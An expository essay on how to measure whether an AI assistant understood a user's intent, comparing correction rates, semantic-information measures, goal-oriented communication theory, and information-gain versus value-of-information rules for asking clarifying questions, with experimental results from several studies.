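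The same percentages could come from two assistants that misread equally often. Suppose both misread 20% of requests, but one states the day it has booked and the other just says "Done". Users might correct 90% of the first assistant's misreadings and 15% of the second's, which gives 18% and 3% again. The first assistant would look six times worse because its replies let users see its mistakes.

### Corrections and silence as measurements

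A correction such as "No, Friday" gives the user's intended meaning, so a tester can use it to calculate average distortion or the logarithmic score. But a tester would be wrong to treat the number of corrections as the number of misreadings, or silence as a sign of success.

Suppose an assistant misreads 200 of 1,000 requests. Users correct half of those, and they also "correct" 5% of the accurate readings because they have changed their minds or expressed themselves badly:

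| | User corrects | User says nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI misread the request | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| AI read it correctly | 40 | 760 | 800 |

The correction rate is 14%, while the true misreading rate is 20%. Of the users who made no correction, 12% got a misreading. Knowing whether a user made a correction reduces the uncertainty about whether the AI misread the request from 0.72 bits to 0.57 (a difference of 0.16 before rounding), so most of the uncertainty remains.

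Identifying the corrections in a log also introduces errors. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations. Negative feedback was common in later turns, and praise was rare. GPT-4o-mini detected 36% of the feedback, positive or negative, in the same conversations, and 39% of the turns it flagged contained no feedback.

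Users also give negative feedback for reasons other than being misread. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a label on a chart's vertical axis, which the user may not have thought of until they saw the chart. Praise isn't reliable evidence of understanding either. In one of their two datasets, many of the prompts that led to praise came from users who were trying to get a model to do something harmful and praised it for going along.

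A user's own report of dissatisfaction is better evidence than an outsider's guess, but it is hard to recover from the text. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the responses that dissatisfied them. They tested whether a program could identify those responses from what the user wrote next. On the main score, average precision, random guessing would get 17.8%, GPT-5.1 got about 26%, and the best methods got about 33%. A small model that saw only the assistant's response got 32%, so the user's reply added very little in that case.

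Saito and colleagues could test only dissatisfied users who wrote another message, which leaves out those who gave up, and there may be many of them. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), which examined students' conversations with ChatGPT, found that messages such as "thats still wrong" were among the strongest signs that a student would soon stop. Shaikh and colleagues found that 10.7% of sessions in one dataset were restarts, in which a user came back within 30 minutes and tried an earlier request again. Someone who looked only at the abandoned session might count the lack of a further message as success.

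A user's silence is even weaker evidence of understanding when the user never sees how the AI interpreted the message. Abbaschian imagines a head of state who asks an AI to write to a defence ministry about an action, without saying whether the ministry should prepare for it or carry it out. The AI assumes the ministry should carry it out, and the ministry's own AI summarises the letter as an order. Neither the leader nor the minister objects, because neither sees where the meaning changed.

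A tester can estimate how many misreadings went uncorrected by asking a random sample of silent users what they wanted. In the example with 1,000 requests, asking 86 of the 860 silent users would uncover about 10 misreadings, so the tester could estimate about 100 among all silent users. The tester should ask promptly, and should ask "Which day did you want?" instead of "Did the assistant understand you?"

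## Can understanding be measured by what the message helps the user achieve?

Asking a sample of users which day they wanted to meet gives good evidence, but it takes up their time. A tester could instead check whether the meeting took place on a day that served the user's purpose, and whether that would have happened without the user's message. This test belongs to Weaver's effectiveness level, which concerns whether a message leads to the conduct the sender wanted.

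### Information that a system needs

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a measure based on results. They count information as semantic only if a system needs it to go on existing. They start with any statistical link between a system and its surroundings, such as mutual information, and work out which part of that link helps the system persist. The procedure has three steps:

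1. Choose a viability function V, a number for how well the system is persisting. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative of the entropy of the system's state, because a living thing can occupy only a tiny share of the arrangements its atoms could take.
2. Scramble the link. If p(x,y) is the probability that the system is in state x and its environment in state y, replace it with p(x)p(y). Each state is as common as before, but systems and environments no longer match.
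3. Let the original and scrambled versions run for a chosen time, then compare them.

The value of the information is the difference in viability at the end:

ΔV = V(original) − V(scrambled)

Moving rocks from one field to another hardly changes how many crumble within a year, so this value is close to zero for a rock. It is also low for a hurricane, which persists about as well an hour later over a different stretch of warm ocean. A bird that has hidden food and remembers where is more likely to die in an unfamiliar forest, so the value is high for the bird.

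Scrambling all the information shows that some of it mattered, but not which part. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a system with 1 bit of information about which of two places contains food, and 1,000 more bits about its environment that make no difference to its survival. To find the part that matters, they scramble only some of the information, by merging states of the environment so the system can't tell them apart. The amount of semantic information is the least that can remain without changing the system's viability, which in this example is 1 bit out of 1,001.

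A user might write a calendar assistant a long email describing their weekend and then ask it to schedule something for Friday. Wang and colleagues' measure depends on how many of the words a decoder can recover, so retaining the description of the weekend would raise the score. Under Kolchinsky and Wolpert's approach, only the request for Friday would count, provided that the day is what matters to the outcome.

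### Whose goal counts for an assistant

Taken literally, the definition counts information as semantic only if it helps the assistant persist. The program will keep running whichever day it books, so the day would carry no semantic information. Over a longer period, a company might withdraw an assistant that annoyed its customers. The semantic information would then be whatever kept customers coming back, which might include how much flattery each of them likes. Using the user's survival instead doesn't help, because that doesn't depend on the day of the meeting either.

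An alternative measure would replace survival with the user's goal. *A Role for Bottom-Up Synthetic Cells in the Internet of Bio-Nano Things?* makes a similar change for artificial cells that are not alive, replacing survival with the completion of a set task, such as producing a toxin that kills cancer cells.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert would object that an outsider is then choosing the goal. They criticise earlier theories for this, because the resulting information is meaningful to the scientist who assigns the goal and not to the system itself. They admit that the scientist also chooses their viability function, but reply that viability applies to any physical system and that nearly every other goal requires the system to continue existing. This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to find out what is meaningful to a bacterium. But when we ask whether an AI understood its user, we want a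 standard from outside the AI, and the user's goal provides one.

Suppose half of an assistant's users want a booking on Monday and write "forward", while the other half want Friday and write "back". A tester scrambles the link between what users write and what they want by replacing a user's message with one from a randomly chosen user, then checks whether the assistant's booking suits the original user.

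| Assistant | Success with the user's own message | Success with a random user's message | Value of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the users' convention | 100% | 50% | +50 points |
| Follows the opposite convention | 0% | 50% | −50 points |
| Always books Friday | 50% | 50% | 0 |

This test detects the reversed assistant, which has the maximum mutual information with its users' intents. Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow for negative values, giving the example of a mutant bacterium that senses where food is and swims away from it. However, the number of bits doesn't show whether the value is positive or negative. Any scrambling would change the success rate of either of the first two assistants, so by the definition both have 1 bit of semantic information.

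The test also has an advantage over counting successes. If 90% of users wanted Friday, the assistant that always books Friday would succeed 90% of the time. But it would do equally well if each user's message were replaced with a random user's, so the value would still be zero.

### Reaching a goal without a shared language

A user can also use results to overcome a misunderstanding while it is happening. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011) study when this is possible. They drop Shannon's assumption that sender and receiver have already agreed on a code. In their example, a computer has to print an image but has no information about which format the printer accepts.

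Their model has a user with a goal, a server that might help, and an imaginary referee who watches the exchange and decides whether the user has achieved the goal. They treat the meaning of communication as the goal it achieves. They call a server helpful if at least one possible user could reach the goal with it. Their central result is that a user who can sense progress towards a goal can reach it with any helpful server, even without knowing the server's language in advance.

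Sudan's *Communication Amid Uncertainty* explains the idea with a tourist who asks for directions in a city whose language they don't speak. The tourist can try one interpretation of the directions after another until one leads to the right place. This works only if the tourist can recognise the destination, because wrong interpretations would also lead somewhere. The tourist may learn very little of the language, but Sudan doesn't count that as a failure, since the rest of it wasn't needed to find the way.

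Juba and Vempala, in *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning*, restate the theorem for goals that a user pursues over an endless series of sessions. The user succeeds if only finitely many sessions go wrong. The main conditions are:

- The user can list the possible strategies one by one, and at least one of them works with this server.
- The user's sense of progress is *safe*: if things keep going wrong, the user eventually gets a negative signal.
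- It is also *viable*: with some strategy that works, the signals eventually become positive and stay that way.

The user then tries each strategy until the signals turn negative and moves on to the next. With the reversed assistant, a user who wants Monday writes "forward", sees the meeting appear on Friday, and writes "back" next time. An assistant that replies only "Done" and hides the calendar would prevent this, because the signal would not be safe. The signal would also be useless if the user complained about every booking, because it would be negative even when the booking was correct.

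Goldreich and colleagues prove that sensing is necessary for a strategy to work with every helpful server when the goal has to be achieved only once. Sensing isn't strictly necessary when the sessions go on forever.

Trying every strategy can take a very long time. *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs* (Juba and Sudan, 2010) describes this as a principal criticism of the earlier results. The problem is unavoidable in general, because a server may require a password. If the password has 20 binary digits, there are more than a million possibilities, and a wrong guess rules out only one. Juba and Vempala show that for simple goals, where each session is a single exchange, finding a strategy is equivalent to a standard machine learning problem in which a learner makes predictions and finds out whether each was right. The user can therefore find a strategy efficiently if the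 possible strategies are simple enough. Goldreich and colleagues present their method as a proof that success is possible and don't recommend using it in practice.

The theorem is more useful as advice to designers than as a measure of understanding. It suggests an assistant should make its results visible so users can tell when it has misread them. But success in this sense can come entirely from the user's efforts. For example, a user who has learned to write "back" for Monday gets the right day from an assistant that still interprets both words the wrong way round.

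The theorem also allows any finite number of mistakes, and a single mistake can be serious. If an assistant sends a confidential offer to the wrong client, it can't undo the mistake by trying another interpretation, so it would have done better to ask first.

### Which question is worth asking

An assistant that can ask only one question needs a way to choose it. One option is information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about the intent. If u is the user's request and o is the user's answer to question q, it is:

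information gain(q) = H(M|u) − E[H(M|u,o)]

H(M|u) is the assistant's uncertainty before asking, and the second term is its average uncertainty afterwards, over the answers it expects.

The alternative is value of information, the expected improvement in the outcome. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* defines it by comparing the best the assistant can do after hearing the answer with the best it can do now. If v(a,m) is how good response a is for a user with intent m, then:

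value(q) = E[max over a of E[v(a,M)|u,o]] − max over a of E[v(a,M)|u]

In the paper's example, a user wants a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table matters more, even if the assistant is equally unsure of both answers.

Suppose an assistant handling a calendar request is 95% sure which day the user means but has no idea which of two colours they want for the entry. Getting the day wrong would be 100 times as bad for the user as getting the colour wrong. The assistant could settle either point by asking directly.

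| Question | Chance of an error without asking | Cost of an error | Information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which day?" | 5% | 100 | 0.29 bits | 0.05 × 100 = 5 |
| "Which colour?" | 50% | 1 | 1 bit | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |

An assistant that maximises information gain asks about the colour, and one that maximises the value of information asks about the day. If answering a question takes the user 1 unit of effort, only the question about the day is worth asking.

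A question can also reduce uncertainty without having any value. Suppose the assistant asks whether the request concerns the weekly team meeting. There is an 80% chance that the user will say yes, which would make Friday certain. If the user says no, the probability of Friday falls to 75%. The expected information gain is 0.12 bits, but the assistant would book Friday either way, so the answer wouldn't improve the outcome. (It might have some value if the assistant could ask a second question after a "no".)

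*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) shows that information gain is a special case of value of information. If the assistant's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true intent, its expected reward is −H(M|u) before asking and −E[H(M|u,o)] after, and the difference is the information gain. Information gain is therefore the right measure for improving the assistant's logarithmic score, but a user may instead want the meeting to be on the right day.

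Neither quantity measures whether the assistant has understood the user, because both depend on the assistant's own beliefs. If it is certain that "forward" means Friday, the expected gain from asking about the day is zero on both measures, even if the user wants Monday and the assistant has judged accurately how bad a mistake would be.

### A test of the two rules

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR, a method that decides whether to ask a clarifying question by estimating the value of information. For each ambiguous question, a language model lists five things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then generates five clarifying questions, simulates how a user with each intent would answer them, and estimates how much the answers would improve its final response. The method subtracts a penalty for long messages and asks only if asking is worth more than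 responding immediately.

The experiment compared REVOIR with an otherwise similar method that maximises information gain, and with entropy thresholding, which keeps asking questions until the model's beliefs are concentrated enough. It used CondAmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous questions with a recorded answer for each interpretation. One language model played the user, and another scored the final answers from 0 to 1.

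When the assistant's answer ended the exchange, the three methods gave answers of similar quality, but with GPT-5.4-mini the other two methods asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR's best score was 0.553, after an average of 5.6 questions, and the information-gain method's best was 0.540, after 5.3. Asking up to nine questions didn't improve the information-gain method's score.

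These differences look tiny partly because the range of scores is narrow. The same Llama model scored 0.495 when it answered immediately and only 0.619 when it saw the recorded answer and put it in its own words. REVOIR closed 47% of that gap at its best, and the information-gain method closed 36%. A method that took a majority vote among 20 samples of the model's reasoning scored higher than REVOIR, at 0.564, but it used more than three times as much text as the REVOIR setting that used the most.

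The result changes when users can correct an answer, because acting then also produces information. In the calendar example, suppose the user will see the booking at once and can fix it, at a loss of 1. Booking the likelier day then has an expected loss of 0.05, so a question isn't worth asking if it causes the user a larger loss.

REVOIR took this into account. The table shows each method's best result with Llama 3.1 8B when users could correct the answer:

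| Method | Score | Questions | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 0.569 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Information gain | 0.577 | 5.7 | 1.3 | 6.9 |
| Entropy thresholding | 0.541 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 11.9 |

The information-gain method gave slightly better answers than REVOIR here, but it needed nearly twice as many questions and corrections. At all seven limits on message length, REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers than when its first answer was final. Its total number of questions and corrections was also lower at six of the limits, while the information-gain method's total was higher at all seven. With GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, REVOIR had the best scores of all the methods when users could make corrections.

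Giving a model more time to reason didn't have the same effect. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that it used the extra reasoning to write a better answer instead of to determine whether it needed more information.

### Household tasks and real people

The second test, ADAPT, involves cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen. A user might ask for an omelette without mentioning preferences such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. When given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR's best version satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences after about two questions. A model that earlier researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied about 44% after nearly ten. A model that had to keep asking satisfied about 52% after 22 questions.

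These large differences don't show that value of information is better than information gain, because this test included no information-gain method. Some of the improvement came from how REVOIR represented preferences. The best version tracked each preference separately. Another version worked with complete sets of preferences, and without examples of other users it satisfied only 33% to 36%, about the same as a standard method that didn't calculate the value of questions.

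The users in both tests were simulated. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked the question-answering simulator by asking nine people to read conversations and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. The researchers dropped one person's responses, because two people had been given the same conversations by mistake, and excluded one tie. The others agreed with the simulator on 72 of 89 conversations. They accepted most of the answers it accepted, but also 10 of the 18 it rejected. Real users might therefore make fewer corrections than the experiment assumed, perhaps because they don't notice a mistake. In a further test, the simulated users gave unhelpful replies such as "Just go with your best guess" a fifth of the time, and REVOIR kept most of its advantage.

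*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* provides some evidence from real people, who tried to recreate a picture with an AI image tool. The researchers trained a model by hiding details from picture descriptions and rewarding it for recovering them through questions. In 456 sessions with 76 people, the trained model produced closer matches than the original model and asked fewer questions. This suggests that skill learned from simulated users can carry over to real ones. But the reward counted all hidden details equally, so the study doesn't test whether a model can tell which details matter most to a particular person.

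### The case for information gain

Calculating the value of information requires a judgement of how good or bad each outcome would be, and an assistant often has little idea. If every mistake is about equally serious, reducing uncertainty is a sensible substitute. In the calendar example, if getting the colour wrong were as bad as getting the day wrong, both rules would favour asking about the colour.

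*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) uses information gain to create training data without asking people which clarifying questions are good. Five different language models each answer a request, and a program groups the answers by meaning, as in semantic entropy, and calculates their entropy. One of the five also writes three clarifying questions and an imagined reply to each. The five models then answer the request again, given each reply in turn, and the system keeps the question whose reply reduced the entropy most.

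Suppose three models take "forward two days" to mean Monday and two take it to mean Friday. The entropy of their answers is 0.97 bits. If the imagined reply to "Earlier or later?" brings them all to the same day, the gain is also 0.97 bits. A question about the calendar colour wouldn't reduce the disagreement over the day, so its gain is zero unless the models' answers also mention colours. Measuring entropy over answers therefore filters out some irrelevant details, but not those that change the answer in ways the user doesn't mind.

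Yang and colleagues trained one model on questions chosen by information gain and another on questions chosen without it. On their main test set, the first model asked about the right missing detail 55% of the time and the second 43%. The first model's questions were also more similar to the reference questions, scoring 67 out of 100 compared with 52 for the second. The differences were large on two other test sets as well. Choosing questions by information gain clearly improved the training data.

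However, the comparison was with no ranking, so it doesn't show that information gain is better than value of information. The scores also measure agreement with reference questions, not whether users got what they wanted. The system calculates the gain from a single imagined reply, but the user's actual reply might be quite different.

Entropy was also unreliable for deciding whether to ask for clarification. In 52% of the training cases, it disagreed with a language model's judgement of whether the request was missing something important, and a third model had to decide. Some requests had varied answers but needed no clarification, while others had similar answers despite lacking essential details. Using different models helped catch more of the requests that lacked details. On a set of vague instructions, 88% of which needed clarification, comparing repeated answers from one model flagged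 34%, and comparing answers from five models flagged 73%. Five models can still misread a request in the same way, in which case the entropy is zero and the user isn't asked to clarify.

### Success without understanding

Giving users what they want doesn't prove that an assistant understood them. In *Learning to Clarify*, the untrained model recovered 14.8% of the hidden details without asking anything, by filling the gaps with plausible guesses. In the kitchen experiment, an assistant that never asked still satisfied about 28% of preferences, because some people want what the assistant would have done anyway.

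*When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) examines who benefits from such guesses. In its model, each user belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes but occasionally departs from the group's taste. The assistant knows how common each taste is. It can ask about individual preferences, but each question is as bad for the user as one wrong guess.

Suppose a trip involves ten choices between museums and restaurants. Eighty per cent of users mostly prefer museums, 20% mostly prefer restaurants, and everyone departs from their usual taste one time in ten. The figures below follow from the model:

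| Assistant | Correct guesses for museum lovers | Correct guesses for restaurant lovers | Average benefit after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing and always picks museums | 90% | 10% | 7.40 |
| Asks about one choice, then follows that answer for the rest | 82% | 82% | 7.38 |

On average, asking nothing is very slightly better. An assistant that maximises the average benefit would therefore disappoint nearly everyone who prefers restaurants, even though 74% of its guesses would be correct overall. Its success with museum lovers isn't evidence that it understood them, because it would have made the same choices for anyone. Park and colleagues conclude that asking more questions can reduce this inequality.

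An assistant can also succeed by covering every possibility. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from several versions of the film. With reasoning turned up, its direct answers scored higher in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' test than any method that asked clarifying questions, partly because the scoring didn't penalise length. The user gets the right name even if the model hasn't worked out which version they meant. This is often a good way to answer a question, but it doesn't work when the assistant has to choose one option, such as whether to schedule a meeting for Monday or Friday.

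### Failure despite understanding

Results can also understate how much an assistant understood. Given a full list of the user's preferences, a model in the kitchen test satisfied only 65.5% of them. It didn't have to infer what the user wanted, so it missed the remaining third because it had difficulty planning and carrying out the task. REVOIR's score of 59% therefore doesn't mean that it misunderstood the other 41%.

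A tester can partly correct for luck and lack of skill by measuring success in two further conditions. Let s be the assistant's normal success rate, s₀ its success rate without the relevant information from the user, and s₁ its success rate when someone spells out the intent in full. If the assistant recovers the intent in a fraction r of cases and otherwise does no better than it would without the information, then:

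s = r s₁ + (1 − r) s₀

Rearranging gives:

r = (s − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀)

For the kitchen, if s₀ is 27.5% and s₁ is 65.5%, REVOIR's 58.8% gives an r of about 82%. This figure is rough because the assistants used for s₀ and s₁ planned their work differently from REVOIR and had no examples of other users' preferences.

For an assistant that always books Friday, s equals s₀, so r is zero. The reversed assistant has an s of 0, an s₀ of 50% and, if it reads named days correctly, an s₁ of 100%, so r is −1. A real fraction can't be negative, so the assumption behind the formula fails for this assistant, which does worse with the user's message than without it.

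A misreading often does more harm than a missing message, and the formula doesn't allow for this either. An assistant that doesn't know which day to choose may ask, but one that is confident in the wrong day will book the meeting for it. Because r is an average, it also can't show whether the assistant understood a particular user or guessed correctly.
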